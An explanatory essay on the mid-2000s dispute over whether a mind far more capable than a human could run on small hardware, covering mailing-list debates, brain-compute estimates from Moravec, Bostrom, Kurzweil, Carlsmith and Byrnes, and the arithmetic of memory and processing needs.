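# Could a small machine be far smarter than a human? The mid-2000s dispute over algorithms, hardware and data

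## The claim, its meanings and the people who disputed it

Around 2005, people who expected computers to overtake the human mind argued about how big such a computer would have to be. Some thought a machine could be thousands of times more capable than a person without being large. They considered the brain a poor guide to how much hardware thinking requires, and believed a good enough program could do far more with far less. Others thought any such mind would need hardware on the scale of the brain. Still others thought programs and hardware would achieve little until somebody found a way to give a machine what a person learns over a lifetime. They argued on mailing lists, on blogs and at conferences. Most were programmers, academics and enthusiasts, and none had a thinking machine to test their views on.

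Size mattered because it affected who could build such a machine and how soon. Enormous hardware takes money, time and electricity, and other people can see it being built. If ordinary hardware is enough, better software alone could produce the machine, and a single programmer might write that software on a common type of computer. A situation in which existing computers could already run much more capable minds if the software were known is called a hardware overhang. A later essay, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, argues that regulation and monitoring could more plausibly keep anyone from making a dangerous human-level AI if the program needs thousands of high-end graphics chips than if it runs on one 2023 gaming PC.

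The claim in its full form has no known author. Several named people defended parts of it, such as that a desktop computer is enough to make progress in AI, or that physics would permit minds of microscopic size. The phrase "thousands of times more capable, yet not large" combines such parts. Both halves of it are vague, the first even more than the second. "Not large" could describe a computer on sale in 2005 or a microscopic machine that nobody yet knows how to build.

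### What "a thousand times more capable" can mean

"Smarter" can mean thinking faster. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2006), in *What about the Singularity?*, imagined a laboratory that finishes a human-level AI at noon on a Friday and leaves it running over the weekend. If the AI thinks a million times faster than a person, it does more than 8,200 years of thinking in the 72 hours until Monday noon. Kuipers suspected it would go mad from boredom. But nothing in the example makes the AI cleverer than a person at any single step. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, called this kind of advantage "weak superhumanity". He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after living through a thousand years as a dog.

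Vinge also used the number early on, when he imagined a willing slave with 1,000 times its owner's capabilities "in every way". The slave could grant every safe wish and still have 99.9% of its time free. The percentage is right only if "1,000 times" refers to speed of work. A servant could finish a day's tasks in a thousandth of a day without understanding anything its owner could not.

Thinking better, as opposed to faster, can mean using a method with higher algorithmic efficiency, which takes less computation to reach a given result. Adding up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 one at a time takes 999 additions, but a person who knows the formula n(n+1)/2 can reach the answer, 500,500, with one addition, one multiplication and one halving. That person's brain doesn't have to be any faster. Vinge's "strong superhumanity" was a mind superior in this sort of way in every area, though he admitted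 that it was hard to say precisely what it would be like.

Raw processing power describes the machine rather than the mind. It is usually measured in operations per second, the number of elementary calculations a machine performs each second. A word processor does not produce better letters on a computer that performs a thousand times as many operations per second. In June 1999, Billy Brown's *RE: Eliezer's Seed AI concept* quoted a passage that reserved the term "scalable software" for programs that get qualitatively better, not just faster, with more computing power. Its examples were the chess machine Deep Blue and EURISKO, a program that searched for new rules of thumb.

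People already disagreed about how much problem solving improves with computing power. Hal Finney (1998), in *Singularity: Clarifying Timing Claims*, suggested that if computers had problem-solving methods as good as people's and their total power grew to thousands and then millions of times humanity's, problem-solving ability would plausibly grow by a similar factor. The economist Robin Hanson doubted that the link was so direct. He pointed out that progress had sped up greatly over the past hundred thousand years while human brains kept the same cycle speed, and that computers had become vastly faster over the last century without much increase in the rate of progress.

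Mathematics gives a more specific reason for doubt. Suppose that solving a problem with n parts takes 2^n steps, as checking every combination of n yes-or-no choices does. A computer 1,024 times faster can then handle ten more parts in the same time, for example sixty instead of fifty, because 2^10 is 1,024. Some critics have inferred from such cases that machines cannot get far ahead of people. The essayist Gwern considers this conclusion highly unlikely, partly because small advantages in intelligence can bring disproportionate returns. Even if a thousandfold increase in speed only modestly extends what a machine can solve, that extension may be worth a great deal.

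In a talk at the Accelerating Change conference, Vinge (2005) proposed a more pessimistic general rule, that the greatest possible effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's effectiveness. Going from 10^15 to 10^18 operations per second would then raise that maximum by a fifth, counting from a baseline of one operation per second. Vinge had no measurements to support the rule and offered it as one way the expected transformation might fail to happen. There is also no unit for checking a claim of "a thousand times the problem-solving". IQ tests rank people against one another, so a score of 200 does not mean twice the intelligence of a score of 100.

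Finally, a thousandfold advantage may consist of a thousand copies. Damien Sullivan argued in the same 1998 discussion that companies are already superintelligences of this kind, since they build Boeing 747s that no one person can fully understand. Extra copies help less when a task cannot be divided. *Superintelligence 5*, an online discussion of how organisations compare with individuals, gives the example of a shoplifter. A guard at a large chain reacts about as quickly as a person would to someone taking their chewing gum, but the rest of the company adds no thought at that moment. Its staff did their thinking months or years earlier, when they set up the procedures. Writers on superintelligence still draw these distinctions. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes minds that think tens of thousands of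 times faster than people and can copy themselves, and treats better quality of thought as a further gain.

### Running a system and training it

The question "How much computing does it need?" also has two answers for any machine that learns. Running compute is the processing power needed to operate the finished system. Training compute is the total calculation used to produce the system through learning. The two can be very different, just as a book of logarithms took years to calculate but a reader can look up an entry in seconds.

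A small machine might therefore run a superhuman mind that took a very large machine to create. A person could then own such a mind, but no lone programmer could have made it. There would be much less reason to worry about a breakthrough on somebody's home computer, because that would require both creating the mind and running it to take little computing power.

Some participants saw this at the time. In December 1999, just after IBM announced a planned supercomputer called Blue Gene, contributors to the Extropians mailing list discussed what it meant for a "seed AI", their name for an initially limited program able to improve itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young AI theorist, thought that any half-decent seed AI could adapt its own software to the new machine (*Re: Blue Gene*, 1999). He thought it would be worse if nobody could develop the seed's architecture without such hardware. In February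 2007, a contributor to the discussion group of the Hutter Prize, a contest for compressing a sample of Wikipedia, made a similar point, which Matt Mahoney quoted in his reply (*Google Founder*, 2007). The contributor called the distinction between compression and decompression crucial. Finding a very short description of a body of knowledge can take an immense search, while unpacking the description afterwards can take little computation.

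### Good, Vinge and the mailing lists

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. His definition specifies the machine's performance but not its size. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Later writers call this process recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly improves the design of AI systems, including itself or its successors.

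Vinge brought Good's argument to a wide audience in 1993, in a paper for a NASA symposium. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and he based the forecast largely on the steady improvement of hardware. He called it a "far-fetched possibility" that people could make a human equivalent out of hardware weaker than the brain, and only if they accepted that it would think slowly. He thought it more likely that the software would take many false starts and that self-aware machines would come only after computers had become substantially more powerful than brains, so his forecast includes a hardware overhang.

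The Extropians list, a forum for people who hoped to overcome biological limits through technology, became one of the main places where such ideas were criticised. Hanson organised a discussion of Vinge's claims there in September 1998, and Vinge replied. When asked to bet, Vinge ranked a very rapid takeoff in widely distributed systems as the most likely outcome and failure to get beyond existing software engineering as the second most likely.

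Yudkowsky's circle soon had its own list, SL4, and its own organisation, the Singularity Institute. A note in *The Plan to Singularity*, his programme for bringing about a self-improving AI, dates the institute to July 2000. SL4's membership overlapped with that of the Extropians list. *Re: Making HAL Your Pal* (Arctic Fox, 2001), posted in April 2001, directed Extropians readers to the SL4 archive for its debates about an open-source seed AI. Two further lists, "singularity" and "agi", belonged to the Artificial General Intelligence Research Institute (AGIRI), with which the researcher Ben Goertzel was associated. Mahoney often wrote there, as did Richard Loosemore, Eugen Leitl and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. The Singularity Summits, a series of public conferences, began in 2006. Blogs such as Michael Anissimov's Accelerating Future carried related discussions,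 and in 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the intelligence explosion at length on Overcoming Bias. *Fund UberTool?*, one post in that debate, considers how far a set of tools that improve one another can get ahead of the rest of the economy, and identifies no more than three such episodes in history that substantially changed the world's growth rate.

### Yudkowsky's ladder of 1999

The nearest thing to a forerunner of the claim is a post of 19 February 1999. Jeff Davis had asked the Extropians list whether the hardware of the day could support a self-enhancing AI, leaving aside software, money, electricity and cooling. He defined a superintelligence by its hardware, as a brain with a thousand times the synapses (the connections between nerve cells) and a thousand times the firing rate, which together give a million times as many synaptic events per second. He pictured a disc full of processors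 and wondered whether it would be ten metres thick and a hundred across, or two hundred thick and five thousand across.

In *RE: Is an SI possible with todays hardware?*, Brown (1999) started from the fastest neural-network machine he knew, which could simulate about 37 million simplified neurons at roughly human speed. He estimated that many such machines, with custom networking and several billion dollars, could simulate perhaps 10^12 simplified neurons, which he judged roughly equivalent to one human brain. This approach would therefore fall well short of Davis's superintelligence.

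Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Is an SI possible with todays hardware?*, answered yes "in the literal sense", provided that he had control of all the hardware on the planet and enough time to write the software. More realistically, he thought a seed AI would need a substantial part of the Internet, linked so closely that it worked as one parallel processor. On a single supercomputer he expected no seed AI before 2020. He then set out a ladder of minds, of which these are the middle rungs:

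| Level | Processing power | What it runs on |
|---|---|---|
| Mortal | that of a human | a human brain |
| Transhuman | about 2 to 4 times human | a supercomputer or an enhanced human |
| Superintelligence | 100 to 1,000 times human | a planetary network |
| Power | all that the mass of a planet or star could supply | shells of tiny processors around a star |

The seed AI, "a lot dumber than human", ranked below these, and a level with infinite speed ranked above them. In a parenthetical note under "Power", Yudkowsky added that even without quantum computing, one could theoretically run the entire human race on about a milligram of matter. Six billion people were alive in 1999, so at that rate each mind would need less mass than a bacterium, and a mind with a thousand times human processing power would weigh less than a billionth of a gram.

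The post thus describes a superintelligence that fills a planetary network but would, in principle, also fit on an invisible speck. The two statements are compatible because the network consists of computers that people could then buy or foresee, while the milligram is a remark about the limits of physics. Still, someone reading the lists could easily have come away with either impression. Two years later, J. R. Molloy (2001), in *Re: Kurzweil's new Singularity/AI page*, compared superintelligence at the nanoscale with "Jupiter brains", computers as massive as a planet. He found neither more feasible than the other, though the small one would save a lot of power.

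The ladder also mixes the meanings of "more capable". A transhuman is more capable because of "a higher order of rational reasoning", with only a few times human processing power. A superintelligence has up to 1,000 times human processing power yet runs at "thousands or millions of times human speed". Running a brain's calculations a million times faster would take a million times the processing power, so the figures agree only if each thought takes far less calculation than it does in a brain. Yudkowsky did not explain which meaning he intended, and his website now describes everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier as completely obsolete.

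### Algorithms, hardware or data

In November 2009, Mahoney mentioned all three candidates for the missing ingredient in one SL4 post, *Re: The Jaguar Supercomputer*. Mahoney estimated that a million ordinary processors could simulate a human brain, then remarked that writing the software and obtaining appropriate training data were different problems.

People who gave the algorithms answer held that intelligence depends mainly on how a machine computes, and that the obstacle was that nobody knew the right program. Yudkowsky wrote in *Re: Singularity?* (September 1999) that accelerating AI takes only "a desktop computer, a compiler, and an excellent mind". Michael Wilson told fellow seed-AI designers in 2005 that the first general AI might well be the work of one "mad genius" architect. Justin Corwin disputed this on SL4 in *Fwd: Introduction* (2005), citing Google, whose success rested on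 systems its two founders had not designed. Even if a desktop is enough for the research, the finished mind may need different hardware. In *Re: Neurons vs. Transistors* (1999), Yudkowsky guessed that an AI would need 10^17 operations per second. According to *is it possible to prevent agi*, he later estimated that a home computer from 1995 would be enough. Such a computer managed something like 10^8 operations per second, so the two estimates differ by a factor of about a billion. The later estimate is for human-level AI, not a mind thousands of times more capable.

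The hardware answer is that if evolution needed as much machinery as the brain to produce a human mind, an engineer should expect to need human-equivalent hardware, meaning enough processing power and memory to run a mind as capable as one human at human speed. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the processing power required at about 100 trillion calculations per second. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Nick Bostrom (1998) relied partly on estimates of this kind to forecast superhuman AI in the first third of the 21st century. Ray Kurzweil, in Edge's *One Half an Argument*, expected $1,000 to buy enough hardware to emulate a brain by 2020 and the software to follow around 2030. When one contributor to the Extropians list said that he did not see hardware as the problem, the reply in *Re: Hawking on AI dominance* was that the brain is very busy and uses a fraction of a desktop computer's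 energy.

According to the data answer, an adequate machine with an adequate program would still lack most of what makes an adult capable. In an April 2007 exchange on AGIRI's "agi" list, Leitl distinguished complexity in the code from complexity in the data. He argued that Blue Brain, a project to simulate brain tissue in detail, had a modest program by the standards of commercial software, and that nearly all of the complexity lay in the data it loaded. Legg agreed about the data but would not call the model simple, because a working simulation would have to include a good deal of inborn wiring. Loosemore (2007) thought that genes might supply a coarse wiring plan and some powerful algorithms. The rest of the difference between a baby and an adult, he wrote, comes from those algorithms interacting with the environment.

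## Estimates made from the brain

Anyone who thought a mind needed brain-scale hardware had to estimate how much hardware would match a brain. Nerve tissue doesn't execute instructions, so the estimate depends on how one converts its activity into computer operations. Some people took a part of the brain whose job a computer could already do, measured how much computation the job took, and scaled the result up to the whole brain. Others counted the connections between nerve cells and multiplied by the number of signals each connection carries per second. Their estimates differ by a factor of about a thousand.

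### From the retina to the whole brain

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) based his figure of 100 trillion calculations per second on the retina, a sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eyeball, less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. The retina does some processing on an image before the optic nerve carries the result to the brain, and robot vision programs do something similar. Moravec used those programs to estimate how much computation a given amount of nerve tissue does.

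The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each one reports edges or movement in its own small patch of the scene. The retina gets through about ten of these million-point images a second. An efficient vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point. Matching the retina therefore takes

1,000,000 points × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second.

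The brain has a volume of 1,500 cubic centimetres, about 100,000 times that of the retina, and multiplying the retina's 10^9 by 100,000 gives 10^14. In a later version, quoted in Foresight Institute's *Early retirement*, Moravec compared weights instead. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the 0.02 grams of processing circuitry in the retina, which gives 7.5 × 10^13, or about 10^14.

The weak point is the scaling. By Moravec's own figures the retina has about 100 million neurons (nerve cells) and the brain about 100 billion, a thousand times as many. If one scales by the number of neurons and not by volume, the answer drops to 10^12. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle made a similar calculation from the retina in 1989 and got a range of 10^12 to 10^14, according to a review of the whole subject by Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human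 Brain?*

The retina may also be untypical of the brain. J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who wrote about AI for the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, pointed out that it is probably highly optimised for its one job, doesn't learn, and contains little of the long-distance wiring that fills much of the brain. He treated 10^14 operations per second as a reasonable upper limit for doing the brain's work, and guessed that human-level thought needs between 10^13 and 10^14.

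Moravec used chess to check his estimate that the brain is equivalent to a computer running 10^14 instructions per second. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed chess moves at a speed equivalent to about 3 × 10^12 instructions per second on a general-purpose machine, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would make the near-equal match consistent with the estimate. But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. If the brain were equivalent to 10^16 instructions per second, the match would imply an efficiency of about one in 3,300, which is hardly less believable, since the brain did not evolve to play chess.

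Moravec's estimate of 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain allows 1,000 for each of its 100 billion neurons. He accepted that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can send 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. His estimate assumes very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, and writing such a program requires knowing what the group does.

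### Counting the signals

Bostrom instead multiplied four numbers. He assumed 10^11 neurons, 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals per second across each synapse and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10^17, which he gave as 10^17 operations per second. He thought the true value could not be much higher, but it might be much lower because the brain seems highly redundant. Large pools of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise, and a computer would not need this redundancy. He therefore used Moravec's 10^14 as the lower end of his range. He also saw no reason why the retina should be more redundant than the cortex and, if anything, expected the opposite.

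Kurzweil used both methods. Carlsmith traces his various figures to their origins:

| Operations per second | Where Kurzweil got the figure |
|---|---|
| 10^14 | a working model of how the brain locates sounds, scaled up |
| 10^15 | a simulation of 10^4 neurons of the cerebellum that took 10^8 calculations per second, scaled up to 10^11 neurons |
| 10^16 | 10^14 connections, each able to act about 200 times a second |
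| 10^19 | the same count with 1,000 calculations for every signal, as an upper limit for copying a particular person's personality |

The figure usually associated with Kurzweil was 10^16, a hundred times Moravec's. Hall (2006) argued in *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?* that the two estimates are consistent because they describe different projects. Moravec estimated the power needed to reproduce the brain's functions with whatever programs do the job. Kurzweil assumed that engineers would have to simulate the brain's workings in more detail, so his estimate also covers all the steps that the brain happens to take. Hall put the range for a human-equivalent machine at 10^13 to 10^16, and concluded that a million-dollar computer of 2006 already had enough power for Moravec's project and lacked only the program.

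Hall's 2007 book *Beyond AI*, in a passage reprinted in Foresight Institute's *HEPP*, turned these figures into units of "human equivalent processing power". A Kurzweil unit is 10^16 and a Moravec unit is 10^13.5, an average of the figures in Moravec's books. Hall added a Minsky unit of 10^11, named after the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who kept insisting that existing computers were powerful enough. This unit is the speed of a top-end PC at the time and is not based on the brain.

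Bostrom pointed out that engineers can replace a thousand neurons with a short program only once they understand what those neurons do, and that they might first have to build a whole artificial brain neuron by neuron to learn this. In that case, the first human-level machines would need closer to 10^17 operations per second, and only the second or third generation could run on 10^14.

### A thousand human-equivalents

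A machine with a thousand times human processing power would have needed to perform roughly 10^17 operations per second by Moravec's estimate (1,000 × 10^14), or 10^19 by Kurzweil's (1,000 × 10^16).

For machines of the time, *Beyond AI* gives about 10^11 for a top-end PC and somewhat more than 10^14 for a $30 million Blue Gene supercomputer. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts the theoretical speed of Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips, at over 10^20, or about 10^15 per chip. The H100 dates from 2022, and the report says that peak chip speeds have grown about threefold every two years. At that rate, a 2026 chip would reach about 9 × 10^15, or roughly 10^16.

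| Machine | Operations per second | Number needed, Moravec | Number needed, Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-end PC, about 2006 | 10^11 | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Blue Gene supercomputer, 2007 | 10^14 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Nvidia H100 chip, 2022 | 10^15 | 100 | 10,000 |
| AI chip of 2026 (extrapolated) | 10^16 | 10 | 1,000 |

On either estimate, the machine would have been enormous in 2007. A thousand Blue Genes would have cost $30 billion, and a hundred thousand would have cost $3 trillion. Anyone who said then that the machine did not need to be large had to believe either that much better hardware was coming or that the brain-based figures were far too high. By 2026 hardware had improved so much that ten chips in a single cabinet would be enough on Moravec's figure, while Kurzweil's would take a modest data centre, about a tenth of Colossus.

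These are peak speeds at low numerical precision, and real programs rarely reach them. Memory is a bigger problem. Moravec allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, or 10^14 bytes. A thousand separate minds would therefore need 10^17 bytes, although a thousand copies of one mind could share much of what they know and would need far less. The supercomputer El Capitan performs 1.74 × 10^18 operations per second, enough for about 17,000 of Moravec's human-equivalents, but its 5.4 petabytes of fast memory (a petabyte is 10^15 bytes) would hold only 54. The gap between processing power and memory has been widening for decades. Zanichelli and colleagues find that El Capitan has about 42,400 times the processing power of a leading Japanese supercomputer of 2004 but only 540 times the memory.

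### Would the wiring fit on a PC's disk?

Mahoney and Dennis Gorelik also discussed memory on AGIRI's "agi" list at the end of November 2007. Mahoney had described a cortical column, a small block of brain tissue, as 10^5 neurons in which any pair could connect and about 10% of pairs did. He proposed to model each column as a table with a row and a column for every neuron, and a human brain as a million such tables. Gorelik replied on 30 November that only a poor design would need the full table, since nine tenths of it would be empty. A program could instead list, for each neuron, the addresses of the 10,000 others it connects to. He calculated that these lists would take 8.5 gigabytes, and PCs had had disks of that size for about ten years.

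The idea is sound but the multiplication is wrong. An address that can pick out any one of 10^5 neurons takes 17 bits, and Gorelik allowed 4 more bits for the strength of the connection, which makes 21. He multiplied by four where he should have added four, and then used 10,000 neurons instead of 100,000 along with a misplaced zero, two slips that cancel out. Done correctly, the sum goes like this:

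| What is stored | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron's connections | 10,000 × 21 bits | 26 kilobytes |
| One column | 26 kilobytes × 10^5 neurons | 2.6 gigabytes |
| A human brain | 2.6 gigabytes × 10^6 columns | 2.6 petabytes |

So a column would have fitted on an old PC disk with even more room to spare than Gorelik thought. A brain would have filled 2,600 one-terabyte disks. This figure is a little low, because a 17-bit address cannot identify a neuron in another column. Identifying one neuron among 10^11 takes 37 bits, and using an address of that length for every connection would bring the total to about 5 petabytes. Mahoney (2009), in *The Jaguar Supercomputer*, estimated 4 petabytes by allowing four bytes for each connection. Jaguar, one of the largest computers of that year, could have stored this on its 10 petabytes of disk but not in its 0.3 petabytes of memory.

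Mahoney replied to Gorelik that a list takes less space than a table but more time to process. A processor that follows addresses to scattered places in memory spends most of its time waiting, while one that reads straight through a table can work on many entries at once. He added that by Gorelik's own numbers the table took only twice the space. This is true of the corrected sum, in which a table of 10^10 four-bit entries fills 5 gigabytes and the list fills 2.6.

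In June 2008 Mahoney worked out a design along these lines in a discussion with Ed Porter, another regular on the list. A million processors would each simulate one cubic millimetre of brain tissue and store its connections in a 1.25-gigabyte table of single bits. Each processor would have to read its whole table every 20 to 100 milliseconds, or 12 to 60 gigabytes per second. Porter objected that a synapse has a sign and both short-term and long-term strengths, so each entry needs at least two bytes. This change alone would raise the total storage from 1.25 petabytes to 20. He also doubted that ordinary processors could update so many connections in time.

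Mahoney was arguing for large hardware here, but he conceded that more efficient designs than the brain probably exist, because engineers don't have to use slow neurons. To find edges in a picture, for example, the brain keeps a separate copy of the same edge detector for every part of the visual field, while a computer can store one copy and slide it across the image. In *The Jaguar Supercomputer* in 2009, he supposed that one could get by with less if the goal was to produce some brain that passes for human rather than copy a particular one.

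### How much of a brain does an AI need?

Gorelik's second argument doesn't depend on his arithmetic. A mouse has to recognise sights and sounds, control its muscles at high speed and survive in a dangerous world. He thought these jobs take up most of its brain and that an AI could do without them.

According to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, the visual cortex makes up 18% of the neocortex (the brain's folded outer layer), and the cerebellum holds half of the brain's neurons. The essay regards the cerebellum largely as a workaround for slow nerve signals. The regions that store language and general knowledge amount to perhaps 10% of the cortex. If an AI needed only that tenth, Moravec's figure would fall to roughly 10^13 and Kurzweil's to roughly 10^15. This tenfold saving is much smaller than the hundredfold difference between their estimates. By the essay's estimate,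 omitting functions an AI could do without, such as smell, would save only about a factor of two.

There are also reasons to doubt that the rest of the brain is dispensable. Mahoney pointed out that neural networks, unlike most other methods, work for vision, speech, language and robotics. If the brain uses much the same machinery for seeing and for reasoning, a designer cannot simply remove one and keep the other. Hall's later post for the Foresight Institute comes close to reversing Gorelik's argument. A squirrel, with a brain much smaller than a person's, moves through the physical world more fluently than any robot of the time, but it does not form new concepts. Hall suspected that learning new concepts is what requires the human brain's vast resources, so leaving out the animal skills would not remove most of the computing power needed.

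A stronger form of Gorelik's point is that brains may be badly suited to some kinds of thinking. Arithmetic is the clearest case. Moravec put a person's general ability to calculate at under one instruction per second. For this task, which a pocket calculator can do, the brain-based figure of 10^14 overstates the hardware required by a factor of more than 10^14. Chess is a less extreme case, but the AI researcher Paul Christiano remarked in 2018 that a program can play far better than any human with a "brain" much smaller than an insect's. He thought science makes better use of the human brain than chess does, though nobody knew by how much, and he found it conceivable that a mind on the scale of a crow's, designed for science from the start, would beat people at it. If he is right, the hardware needed could be reduced by much more than a factor of ten.

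### Porter and Loosemore on what the number rests on

Later in June 2008, Porter argued with Loosemore on the same list, in a thread about what AI hardware $33,000 and $850,000 would buy. Porter said he had held the same view since 1970, when he spent his final year at Harvard working through a reading list from Minsky. Minsky was then predicting human-level AI within years on the small computers of the day, which Porter found ridiculous. He believed that human-level thinking requires deep knowledge from experience, and that a machine would need many terabytes of memory and would have to access significant portions of it several times a second. Such hardware was still out of reach for AI researchers in 2008, so he thought nobody could hold the field's broken promises against him.

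Loosemore asked what the figure was based on and whether it was a hunch. He asked if Porter had ever calculated the number of concepts in a human brain, the number of experiences in a lifetime, or the rate at which people group experiences together. In his opinion, people had been saying since 1970 that the next generation of hardware would bring results, and the real obstacle was not knowing how to build a mind.

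Loosemore was right that Porter had given no calculation, but he offered no smaller number himself, and a calculation was available. One byte for each synapse comes to 100 terabytes, and recording the full wiring takes several petabytes. Porter's "many terabytes" would have been a modest requirement if an AI has to store the same information as a brain in the same way. The synapse count doesn't show whether it has to. By Thomas Landauer's estimate, the information in human long-term memory would fit on a compact disc.

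Porter's emphasis on access speed has held up better than his figure. The $33,000 machine he described had 126 gigabytes of memory and could make about 160 million random accesses per second, so it would have needed about six seconds to look up a billion scattered items. Zanichelli and colleagues still name memory capacity and the connections between chips as the main hardware obstacles to simulating a mammal's brain, ahead of processing power.

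### Carlsmith's range

In 2020, Carlsmith, a philosopher working for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made the most thorough attempt to settle the processing figure. He consulted more than thirty experts and compared several methods, giving most weight to counting signals. He assumed 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each carrying an average of 0.1 to 1 signal per second, and allowed 1 to 100 operations per signal. This gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second.

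The main change since the 1990s is in the assumed firing rate. Bostrom assumed 100 signals per second at every synapse. With Carlsmith's rates, Bostrom's calculation gives between 2.5 × 10^14 and 2.5 × 10^15, which removes most of his disagreement with Moravec.

Neurons also have to "decide" when to fire, and here the cost depends on how much biological detail matters. Carlsmith's figures for 10^11 neurons show how wide the uncertainty is:

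| Model used for each neuron | Operations per second for the brain |
|---|---|
| The simplest artificial neuron, updated every 10 milliseconds | 10^13 |
| A two-equation model that reproduces many real firing patterns | 10^15 |
| The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows the flow of ions through the cell membrane | 10^17 |
| A deep neural network trained to imitate one very detailed neuron model | 10^21 |

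Carlsmith thought the Hodgkin–Huxley model was more detailed than necessary. He concluded that 10^15 operations per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain at its tasks, given the right software, and put less than a 10% chance on needing more than 10^21. He acknowledged that these are his own judgements. He also warned that most published estimates multiply synapses by firing rates in much the same way, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because a flaw in that approach would make them all wrong.

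Nobody has been able to test the approach on a whole animal. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. In 2020, no simulation yet behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. By 2025, models could reproduce specific behaviours.

### One gaming PC

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes started from Carlsmith's work and argued that less computing power would be needed. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, published in January 2023, he gave a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card would be enough to run a human-level AI at human speed. By "human-level" he meant able to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. His estimate was for running the AI, not training it, about three years after people had learned how to build such a system, when they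 would have had time to make it efficient.

Byrnes preferred the lower end of Carlsmith's counts, 10^13 to 10^14 signals per second, and thought one operation per signal was plenty. That gives at most 10^14 operations per second, compared with the graphics card's 8.3 × 10^13. He then argued that the real requirement is probably much lower, because a programmer who understood the brain's methods would not simulate neurons at all. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers directly with vastly less work than it would need to simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. Byrnes suggested that this would reduce the requirement by perhaps a factor of 100, but admitted that he had not justified the number.

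In December 2025 he added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo console of 1990 generally ran at about 3 megahertz. One programmer's attempt at a perfect emulator struggled to keep up on a 3-gigahertz PC, which ran a thousand times faster than the console. Imperfect emulators had run on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s, and people could happily play the same games on them. The example supports the principle that exact copying takes much more computing power than approximate copying. It doesn't show how large the difference is for a brain, since the people who wrote the imperfect emulators had a working console to study and knew what each game was supposed to do.

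The strongest criticism came from Jacob Cannell, who replied in the comments. A graphics card reaches its advertised speed only when it multiplies large, full tables of numbers, but the brain's connections are sparse. Filling the gaps with zeros would raise the requirement to about 10^17. Moving data is also a bottleneck. Cannell estimated that a model with 10^14 synapses needs about 10^14 bytes per second from memory, and the card delivers 10^12, so the job would take about 100 cards. Mahoney had made the same point to Gorelik about fifteen years earlier.

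Byrnes answered that the AI needn't store nearly as much as 10^14 bytes. He guessed that an adult brain holds 10 gigabytes of information or less, which the card could read through 100 times a second. Cannell thought this missed the point, because a compact store takes more computation to use. In June 2024 Byrnes raised his limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of people with exceptional memories, such as Kim Peek, who reportedly knew thousands of books nearly word for word, but he kept his 75% estimate. An RTX 4090 has only a fraction of that memory, and it could read 100 gigabytes only ten times a second. At the upper end of his revised range, the claim that one card is enough therefore looks less likely than 75%.

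The disagreement matters less to the question of size than it may seem. Even by Cannell's estimate, a small company could buy the hundred gaming cards needed for one human-level mind. A thousand such minds would need 100,000 cards by Cannell's estimate and 1,000 by Byrnes's.

### Estimates since 2025

More recent work has not narrowed the range. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10^15. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) reports estimates from 10^15 to 10^17 in the literature and warns that the question of how much computation a brain does "has no canonical answer". It uses 10^16, the number in Kurzweil's book twenty years earlier, as a convenient unit.

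Other recent figures are higher. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.72 × 10^18, based on 86 billion neurons, 1,000 to 10,000 operations per firing, and a maximum rate of 1,000 to 2,000 firings per second. Real neurons fire far less often, so this range describes what the brain could do if every neuron fired at its maximum rate. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, starts from Carlsmith's 10^15 and raises it to about 3 × 10^16, on the grounds that the brain is very efficient and AI systems will need more computation to do the same work. Byrnes also started from Carlsmith's figure but argued that AI systems would need less computation.

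The highest figures come from people who want to copy a brain, not just match its abilities. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a range of 10^15 to 10^30 from a 2008 study, depending on how much biology the copy has to include. For their own two simplified scenarios, they conclude that a human brain would need a large cluster, but that existing systems such as Colossus are large enough. In 2024 one group used 14,000 graphics chips for a simplified model on the scale of a human brain. A program that updates a neuron only when a signal arrives could reduce the processing needed by a couple of orders of magnitude.

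### What the brain can and cannot tell us

Carlsmith explains the logic with an analogy. Suppose you want to build a bridge across a river and wonder whether you have enough bricks. If the only existing bridge across it contains 100,000 bricks, you can conclude that 100,000 are enough. But you can't tell how few would do, because you have studied only one bridge, not the theory of bridge-building.

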